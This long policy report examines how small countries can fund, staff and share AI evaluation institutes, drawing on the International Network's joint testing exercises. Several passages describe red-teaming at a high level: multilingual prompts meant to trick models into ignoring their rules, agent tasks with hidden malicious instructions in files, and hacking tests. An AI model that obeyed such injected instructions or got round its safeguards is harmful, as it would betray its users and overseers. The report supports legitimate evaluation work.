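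Other assessment offices in small countries have few staff. Norway's secretariat had nine people in 2012, and the Swiss office had five full-time posts in 2017. The new AI institutes are larger, with an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard.

A country of five million people would raise £4.75 million at the British rate of 95p per resident. An institute with the average budget of $10 million would cost that country $2 per resident, more than any country in the table pays. Tests cost the same everywhere, so a small country has to pay more per person than a large one or run fewer tests.

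### Who can stop the money

| Source of money | Who can stop it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote | Parliament | At every budget, and sometimes during the year |
| Multi-year grant or settlement | The government | Normally when the period ends, but a new government may reopen it |
| Contract with parliament | Parliament | When the contract ends, or earlier if its terms allow |
| Project income | Each client | When each project ends |
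| Philanthropy | The donor | When the grant ends |
| Free credits | The developer or cloud company | When the credits run out, or whenever the company chooses |

An office funded by an annual vote can't safely promise anyone a job beyond the next budget. Congress funded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) this way from 1974, and only sometimes let it carry unspent money into the next year.

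A multi-year settlement makes planning easier. The UK government allotted the AI Security Institute £240 million for the four financial years from 2026/27, an average of £60 million a year. But that money was part of the science ministry's budget, and in July 2026 a new government said that the institute would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reports. The ministers who agreed the settlement may therefore no longer be the ones who defend it. The institute's funding has still grown since the July announcement. In October the government announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

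An office with project income depends less on any single funding vote. Ganzevles and van Est found that demand from outside parliament had given technology assessment offices more varied funding. But clients choose the subject, and a report they dislike may never be published. Eticas finished audits of the Latin American child-welfare software and a national job-matching system, but neither report has been published. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that scattered funding and funders' conditions sometimes prevented Eticas from using a consistent method, which makes its findings harder to compare.

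Donors can make an evaluator more open. The Lacuna Fund, which supported the African benchmark IrokoBench, requires grant holders to publish their data and results. However, its backers include Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which develops frontier models.

Free credits are the riskiest source of support because the company providing them may be the one being evaluated. They also take work to obtain. According to Adan and colleagues, IrokoBench relied on five short-term sources of money and credits, each with its own application.

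Governments also accept model credits from AI companies. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's main purpose is to use AI to detect biological threats, not to evaluate those companies' models. An evaluator funded the same way would get up to two thirds of its resources from the companies whose models it tests.

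### Why a project grant doesn't build a standing team

Suppose a foundation gives a university €300,000 to test a hospital's triage tool. Three researchers spend a year getting permission to use patient records, designing the test and publishing a sound report. Four months later, the supplier updates the tool. By then the researchers have other jobs and their permission to use the records has expired, so nobody can check whether the update fixed the faults they found. A grant twice as large might have paid for a better report, but the team would still have broken up after publishing it.

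Adan and colleagues describe a structural mismatch between project funding and the needs of oversight, as well as a shortage of money. Proper oversight of a system in use requires retesting it as it changes, so an evaluator needs dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a mandate that lasts several years. A project can produce an excellent evaluation without creating any of these, and none of the twelve African projects documented all three.

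The argument is more convincing than the evidence for it. Adan and colleagues chose to study projects, most of which have project funding, so they were unlikely to find much standing capacity. Some organisations also survive on a series of projects. Austria's assessment institute raised about a third of its money from projects in 2017, and the Danish foundation has depended mainly on paid work since 2012. But a series of projects doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay to repeat last year's test, especially if funders prefer new questions.

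Making tests cheaper to repeat can help. AfroBench, for example, has a smaller version designed to let others run it at lower cost. But running it still requires paid staff. A small state could pay its core team from a multi-year public budget and use project grants only for extra work, such as adding another language to a test.

### What fifteen people would cost

Suppose a country of five million people sets up an institute with ten technical staff and five others, including a director, a lawyer and a security officer. The prices and quantities in this example are assumptions that a real institute would replace with quotes from suppliers.

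Companies usually charge for a model by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. The computing cost of one test run is:

tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

A test of the benefits chatbot might use 300 questions, with five attempts at each and 2,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 3 million tokens. At an assumed price of €20 per million tokens, averaged over the text the model reads and writes, these would cost €60. If caseworkers spend half an hour writing each correct answer and their time costs €50 an hour, the answers would cost €7,500, making staff time by far the largest cost of the test.

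Hacking tests can use more tokens because an AI agent may take hundreds of steps and reread much of its earlier work at each one. With 100 tasks, ten attempts at each and 2 million tokens per attempt, a run uses 2 billion tokens and costs €40,000. Comparing two models precisely, with one attempt at each of 1,600 different tasks, would cost €64,000 per model.

The institute's annual budget might then look like this:

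| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Ten people at €110,000 | €1,100,000 |
| Other staff | Five people at €80,000 | €400,000 |
| Employer's contributions | 30% of pay | €450,000 |
| Hacking tests | 12 models at €40,000, plus half as much again for trial runs | €720,000 |
| Hardware for open-weight models | Eight rented processors at €2.50 an hour each, all year | €175,000 |
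| Outside experts | 200 days at €1,000 | €200,000 |
| Secure facilities | Isolated network, locked rooms and security checks | €300,000 |
| Offices, travel and administration | €20,000 per person | €300,000 |
| **Total** | | **€3,645,000** |

This comes to about €0.73 per resident. Staff account for 53% of the total and computing for about 25%. Tokens for the chatbot tests cost too little to need their own budget line. The budget for secure facilities would not cover a biological laboratory or the security measures a developer would probably demand before handing over a frontier model's weights.

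The result depends heavily on how long the agents work. Computing would overtake staff as the largest cost if each attempt at a hacking task used about 5 million tokens instead of 2 million. At 20 million tokens, the budget would rise to about €10.1 million, with nearly three quarters going to computing. An institute that tests agents on long tasks therefore needs to limit the tokens per attempt, and should publish that limit with its results, because a model that failed might have succeeded with more tokens.

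The institute could also save €720,000, a fifth of its budget, by leaving hacking tests to others, or it could ask developers for free credits to cover them. Paying for the tests itself would cost each resident about 14 cents a year, a reasonable price for not depending on the companies whose models it tests.

### Pay and recruitment

AI companies pay far more than any government can. According to The New York Times, staff below the senior leaders at the British institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. If the fifteen-person institute paid its ten technical staff €1 million a year each, their salaries would cost nearly three times its whole budget.

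The British institute has narrowed the gap where it can. According to a job advert copied by Jobs Radar, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, combining a base salary and a technical allowance. The advertised post is outside the usual civil service pay framework for digital specialists. The employer pays pension contributions of 28.97% on the base salary but not on the allowance, so an allowance costs the state less than an equal rise in base pay.

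The institute also offers interesting work and early responsibility. Xander Davies, who was 25 in May 2026, leads a team that attacks models' safeguards. He chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Some staff describe their time there as a government "tour of duty". A small state could make a similar offer to its own graduates, but it would need experienced people to train them.

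Pay rules also have to keep up with the market. Pralle and colleagues cite a payroll company's estimate that pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45% since 2023. Bitkom (2026) wants the state-owned company it proposes for Germany to be exempt from federal pay limits.

According to the German Federal Government's *Freedom of Science Act expanded*, the cabinet decided to let some industry-related research institutions pay scientists more than comparable federal employees, provided the salaries don't come from public funds. An AI evaluator that used this exception would need private money for its salaries, and AI companies might be the most willing donors.

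Every remedy for low pay can create a conflict of interest, even higher pay from public funds. If a ministry has to renew each exception to the pay scale, testers have a personal reason not to annoy it. Parliament could avoid this by approving a separate pay scale for testers that lasts several years.

Hiring from developers brings in people who know how frontier models work but may have to test their former colleagues' products. Even Britain, with almost 70 million people, recruits from a small circle. Its AI Security Institute lists a chief technology officer who once led OpenAI's governance team, and a chief scientist and a research director who have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

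Former staff and investors may also own shares. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The company's value has since risen from about $4 billion in early 2023 to perhaps $900 billion, so he probably gave up a lot of money. A strict rule on shares removes a direct financial interest, but some good candidates will not accept the rule.

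People on short contracts may think about their next employer. A waiting period before they can join a company they have tested would help, but in a small country those companies may offer most of the suitable jobs, so the state might have to pay people while they wait. Six months' pay and contributions for one technical employee at the fifteen-person institute would cost €71,500.

An institute that cannot afford to hire people with certain skills can borrow them from other employers on secondment. The British institute advertises secondment as one way to join. But a tester on loan from a developer expects to go back, and will find it hard to criticise the company freely. Borrowing from hospitals, universities and statistics offices is safer, although a doctor on loan should not test the triage tool that their own hospital bought.

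Posts shared with universities have a similar problem. A professor who spends two days a week at the institute can keep a research career and train future testers, but their department may depend on a developer's grants or credits, or a colleague may have built the system being tested.

The founding act of the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) barred its director and deputy director from any other job, and from holding office in an organisation that had a contract with OTA. But for specialists, the office relied heavily on contractors, whom its managers considered essential for emerging fields.

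A small institute could copy this division by employing its director and core testers full-time and borrowing specialists for particular projects. It would need to publish everyone's employers, investments and research funding, and bar people from tests in which they have an interest. If both of the country's experts on triage software had worked for the supplier, the institute could use ten of its 200 expert days to hire a reviewer from abroad for €10,000.

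## Sharing evaluation between countries

The fifteen-person institute would spend a fifth of its budget on hacking tests, and institutes in other countries would probably be testing the same models. If four such countries each tested three of the year's twelve models and exchanged the results, each would pay €180,000 instead of €720,000. But each would then rely on the others to design and run most of the tests.

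### Four degrees of sharing

| Degree of sharing | What a country saves | What control it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Using common tools | Months of programming, and time spent reconciling results | Very little, if the software is open-source |
| Dividing a test among institutes | Most of the translation, computing and staff time | The choice of models, harms and scoring, unless it leads |
| Accepting a foreign finding after a spot check | Nearly the whole cost of the test | The choice of question and method |
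| Founding a joint body | The fixed costs of its own institute | Sole control over priorities, staff and publication |

The best-known shared tool is Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute that sends tasks to a model, handles errors and records each step. Singapore's Moonshot is similar. Any country can copy and change either program, so using one creates little dependence. But both come with many ready-made benchmarks, and a team in a hurry will probably run those before it writes tests for local concerns such as its country's water plants.

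Institutes can divide a test that would be hard for any one of them to run alone, such as judging a model's answers in ten languages. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes an April 2024 agreement between the American and British institutes, the first of its kind, to attack models together and share test data. Other countries have since signed similar agreements.

A joint body saves the most where several small countries would otherwise each pay for a director, a lawyer and a secure network. The five Nordic countries together have about 28 million people. An institute with a budget of €3,645,000 would cost them 13 cents per person a year, compared with 73 cents in a single country of five million.

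### Three scores for one model

The International Network has published three joint testing exercises. The first took place in October and November 2024. The network described it in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, which it published under its old name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested an open-weight model, Llama-3.1 405B, on school mathematics and reading comprehension. The American institute also tested it in 14 languages. The teams knew that the mathematics and reading benchmarks were probably too easy for current models, but they wanted to try out joint testing.

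On the mathematics questions, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but the American team measured 96.4% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. When the teams shared their code and records, they found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and set different limits on the length of the reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, close to the British 94.8%.

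The reading scores ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States, and this time nobody had made a mistake. The American team had let the model reason before answering and had spent longer improving its instructions. A government that saw only the British score would have underestimated what the model could do.

### Ten languages

For the second exercise, in February 2025, the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the tests, a third language model judged the answers, and people in each participating country checked its judgements.

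One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Answers in other languages were usually slightly less safe than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 points, but both models protected privacy better in some of those languages. Both models were weakest against tricks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them handled only about half of these acceptably.

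The automatic judge's verdicts differed from human verdicts in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15% of Telugu cases. Its most common mistake was to accept answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help.

Canada's institute translated and judged the Cantonese prompts, and its experience shows why literal translation isn't enough. Translation software kept mixing Cantonese with Mandarin, so a native speaker had to correct much of the text. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would have been legal there.

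The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) summarises. Britain ran Mistral Large on a public set of 40 hacking tasks and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. Japan and Korea translated the tests. This time the institutes agreed beforehand on instructions for the model and all used Inspect, which saved them much of the work reconciling results afterwards.

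### Agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026).

In Singapore's strand, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and banking. In some tasks, the request was harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. In others, a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. In a third group, the request was harmless but vague, and a careful agent would ask for clarification to avoid sending someone's data to the wrong person.

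The larger agent passed an average of 46% of the tasks, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23%. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were. A technical failure on a vague task counted as a fail, and agents often failed harmless tasks for technical reasons, in about 30% of cases in English. Some tools were also badly built. For example, a simulated search tool didn't accept the normal syntax of the website it imitated.

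Two language models graded the agents' work, and both were unreliable. Depending on the language, one model's verdicts differed from people's in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other's in 23% to 41%. The differences were usually most frequent in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. People passed about 35% of the attempts overall, so marking every attempt as a failure would have differed from their verdicts about 35% of the time.

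In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 hacking tasks and varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Removing one of the tools or changing the instructions made no significant difference.

Two of the results could save a small institute money. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off, so an institute that made five attempts instead of ten could halve its computing bill. Neither model gained much from using more than a million tokens per attempt. One of them often ran out of tokens, but doubling its limit from 2.5 to 5 million hardly helped because it was pursuing unproductive approaches. The result about attempts is probably safer to rely on, because newer models can work usefully for longer and later British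 research found higher success rates in hacking tests when token limits were raised.

### Who did what

Adan and colleagues, whose framework separates control over a test's design from control over its resources, applied it to these exercises. They recorded the role of every member institute in each exercise. Ten institutes and three exercises would give 30 records, but the United States did not take part in the third, which leaves 29. The table shows how far each institute helped to design the exercises and to run the models:

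| Institutes | Part in the design | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | Led all three exercises | In all three |
| Japan and the United States | Each led one exercise | In the one it led |
| Australia | Added new parts to two | In two |
| France | Added new parts to two | In one |
| Korea | Added new parts to one | In one |
| EU AI Office | None documented | In one |
| Kenya | Added new parts to one | None documented |
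| Canada | None documented | None documented |

By this count, the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. However, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists Japan as a leader of the third exercise, alongside Britain and Singapore. Japan may be an exception, because Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran models in that exercise.

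Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, its institute judged answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, with the simulated tools they needed, and helped analyse the hacking tests. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own method. Of the four institutes outside the lead group that helped design the third exercise, only Kenya's has no documented model runs.

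Canada has no documented model runs in any exercise either. It did the translation, judging and analysis for Cantonese and Farsi, and helped with the hacking analysis. Canada is rich and has a large AI industry, so a lack of money can't fully explain this division of labour.

Adan and colleagues also point out that automatic judges did worst in the languages of people who had little control over the tests. No Indian institute took part, for example, although the exercise covered Hindi and Telugu. But the second exercise doesn't fit this pattern, because its judge did worst in Japanese, the language of a co-leader, and disagreed with people in no more than 5% of Kiswahili cases. The choice of judges may explain more, since one of the two judges in the third exercise supports only English, according to its developer.

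Public reports can't show why the institutes divided the work as they did. Canada and Kenya may have chosen to specialise in languages. An institute could also have run models without the reports mentioning it, because the reports may cover the leaders' work more fully. The report on the first exercise names only the three leaders, so it doesn't show what the other seven did. Adan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and plan to interview participants.

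They propose five conditions for fairer exercises:

- Every participant leads at least one type of harm or group of tasks, including its scoring.
- Every participant gets computing power and access to the models directly.
- The terms of access are in writing and last for several years.
- The tasks reflect risks in the participants' countries, and the organisers check automatic judges in every language.
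- Participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped to build.

Kenya's part in the third exercise clearly failed the condition on direct access and partly met three others. The reports give no terms of access.

The last condition is the easiest to meet, and the Network partly met it in the second exercise. Singapore put the multilingual test data online for anyone to use, and anyone can download both models. An institute with suitable hardware could therefore repeat that part of the exercise without permission, but not the hacking tests that used France's internal benchmark. Leading the testing for a type of harm is much more demanding. A team of eight might need most of a year to do it well, and would probably prefer to lead the work on one language.

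### What institutes can tell each other

The published reports are of limited use to a government choosing a model. Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested but don't reveal which did better, and Seah and colleagues don't name theirs. Leaving out these details probably makes it easier for ten governments to agree on a text, but a ministry that needs a chatbot in Kiswahili can't learn from either report which model to buy.

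Canada's institute has suggested how evaluators should decide what to share. According to ISED, they should publish as much as they safely can, and adapt the rest to three audiences:

| Audience | What evaluators can share |
|---|---|
| The public | Purpose, method, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest |
| Trusted governments and institutes | More sensitive results, such as ways of defeating a model's safeguards |
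| The developer | Detailed findings, including weaknesses that it needs to fix |

ISED thinks evaluators have to withhold a large share of even their harmless test questions to keep them out of models' training data. It also thinks members of the International Network are well placed to hold the withheld questions. When questions are dangerous, an evaluator can describe how it wrote and checked them instead of releasing them, and perhaps add invented examples.

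These suggestions don't settle who counts as trusted. ISED gives members of the Network as its example, but most smaller states aren't members. A non-member would have to sign an agreement with a member and show that it can keep secrets.

Commercial terms also limit sharing, because an institute that gets an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement can pass on only what that agreement allows. As far as the reports show, no published joint exercise involved an unreleased model, so the Network has not publicly shown that its members can share such results. A small country could ask a larger partner to include a clause in its next agreement with a developer allowing the partner to share findings with named institutes. The developer may accept this more readily than a request to give another government access to the model.

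Members of the Network have agreed more about methods. They published their first joint guidance in July 2026, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It settles several points that caused trouble in the exercises:

- Evaluators who compare models should always score them in the same way, but may adapt the prompts to each model if they want to see its best performance.
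- They should keep full records of each run, down to the exact version of the test code.
- They should start with a small run and compare the results with published scores. A large difference may mean that the model is running in a damaged or cut-down form.

If all institutes did this, they could check each other's work much more easily. But the guidance covers only automated tests that already exist, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out agents, safeguards, experiments on whether a model helps people do harm, and how to interpret results. It also leaves open which steps to drop when money is short and whether a cheaper version of a test is good enough, which matter a great deal to poor institutes. According to the AI Security Institute, the members will work on agents next.

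### Accepting a foreign result

Suppose the British institute reports that a new model solved 60% of its hacking tasks. A small country that wants to use this result without repeating the test could ask for the records and read a sample.

In the 2024 mathematics test, Singapore first marked 10.1% of the answers wrong, but only 3.8% after the correction. If the correction changed no answer from right to wrong, about 62% of the answers first marked wrong were due to the set-up rather than the model. A small sample would have revealed the problem, since a reviewer who read ten of the answers first marked wrong would have found about six that were due to the set-up. This would have taken an hour or two and required no computing.

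The same reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the British reading score, which was nine points below the American one because the teams had prompted the model differently. To detect such a gap, the small country would have to run some tasks itself with better prompts, which it could do for a model sold to the public but not for one that only the British could use.

The small country also can't learn which tests are missing by reading records. If the British tasks include no attacks on water plants, it can't use even perfect records to judge whether its own plants are safe. It can save most of the cost of a test by accepting foreign results, but it first has to check that the test measures what it needs to know.

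All of this depends on the foreign institute releasing its records. It might show records of tests for dangerous skills only to visitors in a secure room. A small country could then send one tester for a week, which would be far cheaper than building a laboratory.

### Joint bodies

The European Union's AI Office is the most developed joint body. It uses its legal powers over developers on behalf of 27 countries, most of which could not negotiate alone with a frontier developer. Its staff answer to the European Commission, so a single member state can suggest a test but cannot order one.

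The Union's AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 68, as adopted in 2024, the Commission selects the experts, who advise the AI Office and help it develop ways of testing models. Article 90 lets the panel send the office a formal alert if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the Union.

Article 69 is the most useful part for a small member state, because it lets national governments call on these experts to help enforce the Act. Estonia could consult a specialist it could not afford to employ, although the Act allows the Union to charge for the advice. The help has to concern enforcement, so a general study of what new models could do to Estonian water plants might not qualify. An inquiry into a hospital's emergency triage tool probably would, since the Act treats such tools as high-risk. The experts also would not bring computing power or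 access to closed models.

Plans in other regions are less advanced. Segun, Adams and colleagues have proposed an institute for Africa. Adan and colleagues recommend that international bodies fund a permanent institution of this kind and give it the authority to set its own priorities. Without that authority, an African institute could end up with the same role Kenya had, on a larger scale.

ASEAN countries agreed in October 2025 to set up a network on AI safety. Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in the International Network and has by far the most testing experience, so it would probably lead much of the work. Its neighbours would get competent tests quickly, but the region would again have the problem of one institute choosing which harms to test for and how to score the results.

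The Nordic and Baltic countries have a joint centre, New Nordics AI, but its purpose is to speed up the use of AI. A joint testing body would suit these countries well because they are rich and trust each other, and several of their languages are similar enough for testers to read each other's results. A host country might still expect the body to favour its own priorities. The members could reduce this risk by guaranteeing each country a share of the testing time to use as it liked. For example, if five members with ten testers agreed to set aside four for shared work, an equal share of the other six would give each country slightly more than one tester for its own questions.

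### A call from 21 countries

In September 2026, the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, began a more ambitious appeal, backed mostly by smaller states, to keep the most advanced models under human control. When it launched on 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 21 countries and the European Commission had joined. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore.

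The leaders want companies to be required to test models before release, and they want qualified outside experts to get enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and evaluations they can trust, which most smaller states have trouble getting. Finally, they suggest that members of the United Nations consider a new international body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when a model's abilities cross an agreed threshold.

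Such a statement doesn't oblige developers to do anything. The United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, had not signed by 22 September, nor had Britain, France, Japan or India. Of the four countries whose institutes Adan and colleagues count as leaders of a joint exercise, only Singapore signed. An international body founded by the 21 signatories alone would have little power over developers and would lack several of the most experienced testers.

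The call could still be useful if the signatories acted on the parts that don't need anyone else's consent. They could share incident reports and their institutes' results with each other, and together they have enough specialists to staff a serious joint team. The Dutch government later published another joint text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

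### When one institute leads for everyone

Pooling saves money partly by avoiding duplicate tests, but duplicate tests are also how institutes find mistakes. Singapore's low mathematics score was noticed in 2024 only because two other teams had run the same test. In the multilingual parts of the next two exercises, Singapore ran the main tests for every language. Australia and Japan each repeated the tests in one language in the second exercise, and France and Korea tried variations in the third. For most languages, nobody else ran the same test, so a fault in Singapore's code could have affected them all. The people judging the answers in each country would have caught some faults, but probably not a wrong setting that made every answer worse.

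Repeating a test also helps less when everyone uses the same tools. If each of three institutes has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous skill and they test independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If half of that 20% comes from a shared cause, such as a benchmark that doesn't cover the skill, the chance rises to just over 10%, and more careful work by each institute can't bring it below 10%. It would be safer for one of the three to write its own tasks, even if they were less polished.

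Political risk spreads similarly because the leading institutes belong to national governments. NIST (2026) announced in February that the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that Britain has coordinated the Network since December 2025, when the members dropped the word "safety" from its name. When the White House interrupted British access to new models in September 2026, any country that relied on Britain for early warnings lost them too.

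Small states should still share evaluations despite these problems. For most dangerous skills, they would otherwise have no test at all, and an imperfect British result is far better than that. The risk is greatest when a country relies on a single foreign institute and has nobody who could notice a mistake. A team of eight could guard against this by keeping one person who can run Inspect, reading a sample of records from every foreign test it relies on, and comparing results from at least two institutes where they exist. The team should keep running its own tests of the hospital triage tool and the benefits chatbot.

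## How findings reach decisions

A test of a hospital triage tool protects patients only if someone acts on the result. The hospital has to recalibrate the tool, a regulator has to order the hospital to do so, or a ministry has to stop paying for the tool. Evaluators rarely make these decisions, so they have to influence the people who do.

### Three kinds of influence

Researchers who study technology assessment distinguish three effects of a report. It can add knowledge, as when a hospital learns that its AI tool misses more young women than young men. It can change attitudes, as when managers who trusted the tool begin to want regular checks. It can also start action, as when they have the tool recalibrated. These effects needn't come in this order, and they can begin before there is a report. A meeting to plan the test may prompt the hospital to look through its own records.

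Governments care most about whether a report leads to action, which is also the hardest effect to attribute to it. Germany's assessment office, TAB, told EPTA that bills never quote the sources that inspired them and that its reports are one influence among many. Politicians also tend to pick the findings that suit their side. Interviews with assessors and the politicians they serve have mostly found that politicians use reports to understand a problem and seldom to guide a particular decision. Even when a decision matches a report's advice, the politicians may have wanted it before the report was written.

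Showing that a report caused a decision requires some idea of what would have happened without it. This is often easier to estimate for an AI evaluation than for a broad study, because a test addresses a narrow question on a known date. Suppose a ministry writes down in March that it intends to buy a benefits chatbot, an evaluator reports in April that one in five of the chatbot's answers is wrong, and the ministry cancels the purchase in May. A budget cut might also explain the cancellation, but this sequence is much better evidence of influence than a citation in a speech. Similarly, the evidence that SecureBio influenced GPT-6.2 Astra is convincing because OpenAI fixed the exact fault that SecureBio had just reported.

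### Denmark's energy scenarios

A Danish energy project that ran from 2004 to 2007 shows how an office can pursue all three effects at once. Ganzevles and van Est include a detailed account of it.

Energy companies and researchers asked the Danish Board of Technology to bring them together with politicians. Liberalised markets, climate agreements and rising oil prices had changed the energy business, and pressure to make quick profits made it hard for companies to plan for the long term. The Board set up a steering group of ten people from companies, research, campaign groups and public authorities. It also formed a panel of about 20 members of parliament, drawn from every party, which worked like a temporary committee.

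Members of this panel chaired four public hearings in parliament, and the office published a short newsletter after each. The project's targets for 2025 were to halve oil use compared with 2003 and carbon dioxide emissions compared with 1990. At a seminar, the politicians asked for a concrete, easy-to-understand scenario that would meet both targets through energy savings, wind power, biofuels, and electric and hybrid vehicles.

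Specialists from four institutions then built a computer model, STREAM, to calculate whether such a mix could meet the targets, and other experts reviewed it. Five workshops followed on biogas, wind power, district heating, energy savings and electric vehicles. Their recommendations went to parliament in 2007, while the parties were negotiating a new energy strategy.

According to the office's own account, every party in parliament supported the scenarios, which made a "concrete contribution" to the negotiations. The office doesn't identify any measure in the strategy that the parties would have left out without the scenarios. The parties might have agreed on a similar strategy anyway, because oil prices were rising and the industry was asking for long-term goals.

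There is better evidence that the project added knowledge, because other bodies used its work. The environment ministry built on the scenarios when it looked ahead to 2050, and a government climate commission used the STREAM model. The project may also have changed attitudes, since politicians from rival parties spent three years discussing the same figures, but nobody seems to have measured their views before and after.

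An AI evaluator could copy the project's division of work, in which politicians chose the goals and the measures they were willing to consider and specialists did the calculations. A similar panel could decide which of a triage tool's errors matter most and leave the testing and scoring to the evaluator. Such a panel wouldn't necessarily protect the evaluator's budget. The Danish parties agreed to close the office four years after the energy negotiations.

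### What surveys and interviews can show

Independent studies of how parliaments use scientific advice are scarce, and most of the offices' own figures measure attention. The Danish office, for example, reported almost 500,000 downloads of its study of open-source software, but that figure doesn't show that any public authority changed its software.

In a 2009 survey of 50 parliamentarians, which the British parliament's science office reported to EPTA, more than 80% had used the office's briefings more than once in the past year. If the 50 had been a random sample, the true share could have been anywhere from about 70% to 93%, but people who liked the briefings were probably more willing to answer. About 220 members of the House of Commons, roughly a third, had asked to receive every briefing. Both figures suggest that the briefings reached many politicians, but politicians can read a briefing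 without acting on it.

The Flemish institute that closed in 2012 reported that 17 of its 62 projects led to policy recommendations and that parliament explicitly based six resolutions on them, though the institute's list names only five. At most, then, about one project in ten led to a resolution. This probably understates the institute's influence, because the Flemish government sometimes used its results without naming it. But a resolution only expresses parliament's wishes, so even the resolutions may not have led the government to do anything.

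Research by outsiders can reveal obstacles that an office's own figures miss. *Cosmopolitan technology assessment?* (2021) examines a 2011–2015 European project that tried to spread parliamentary technology assessment to more countries. The two researchers both worked on the project, so they were not complete outsiders. They observed it for four years and interviewed 39 politicians, officials and experts, 23 in Portugal and 16 in the Czech Republic.

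The project failed to create the new offices it wanted, and its members instead spread the existing offices' methods and reports. The researchers argue that this made the newcomers dependent on imported knowledge. They also stress that countries differ in how they generate evidence and in what they accept as a sound basis for decisions.

A foreign AI test may be technically sound and still fail to persuade a parliament. For example, a British finding about triage software might do little to convince politicians who expect to hear from doctors in their own country. The national evaluator could repeat a small part of the test at a local hospital and present the results jointly with a doctor.

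### Many rules, few consequences

In their August 2026 survey of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, Schwab and colleagues studied whether the rules require anyone to test AI and whether anyone can act on the results.

Five researchers searched official gazettes, legal databases and government websites. They kept 101 documents that either defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or dealt with risks specific to such models. The researchers normally made one record for each relevant section, noting who had to do what, at what stage and with what legal force. A language model proposed the codes for most records, and a researcher checked each against the original text. The researchers also recorded when a complete search found nothing on a subject. At least one outside expert reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

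They found 382 provisions in total, of which 136 concerned evaluation or the checking of claims about AI. The categories in this table overlap:

| Feature of the provision | Number out of 136 |
|---|---|
| Lets organisations assess themselves | 90 |
| Applies to those who deploy AI | 43 |
| Applies to those who provide it | 40 |
| Gives the task to a national authority | 30 |
| Allows for an independent third party | 30 |
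| Sets up institutes, programmes or tools without requiring a test | 23 |
| Is part of binding law | 6 |

Only two of the six binding provisions apply to the company that built the model. The European Union requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models, and Korea has a weaker article on certification.

Most of the provisions on safety testing don't specify what result would count as a failure. Of the provisions on assessing large-scale risks, fewer than a quarter require anyone to send the assessment to a named authority, and 65% expressly do not. Without that requirement, a company could find a serious danger, keep the report to itself and still comply.

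Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but of these bodies, only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. Of the 144 public bodies that the survey recorded, 48% can enforce rules, but only four of the 31 created specifically for AI can do so. One of those four has only been proposed, in a Kenyan bill.

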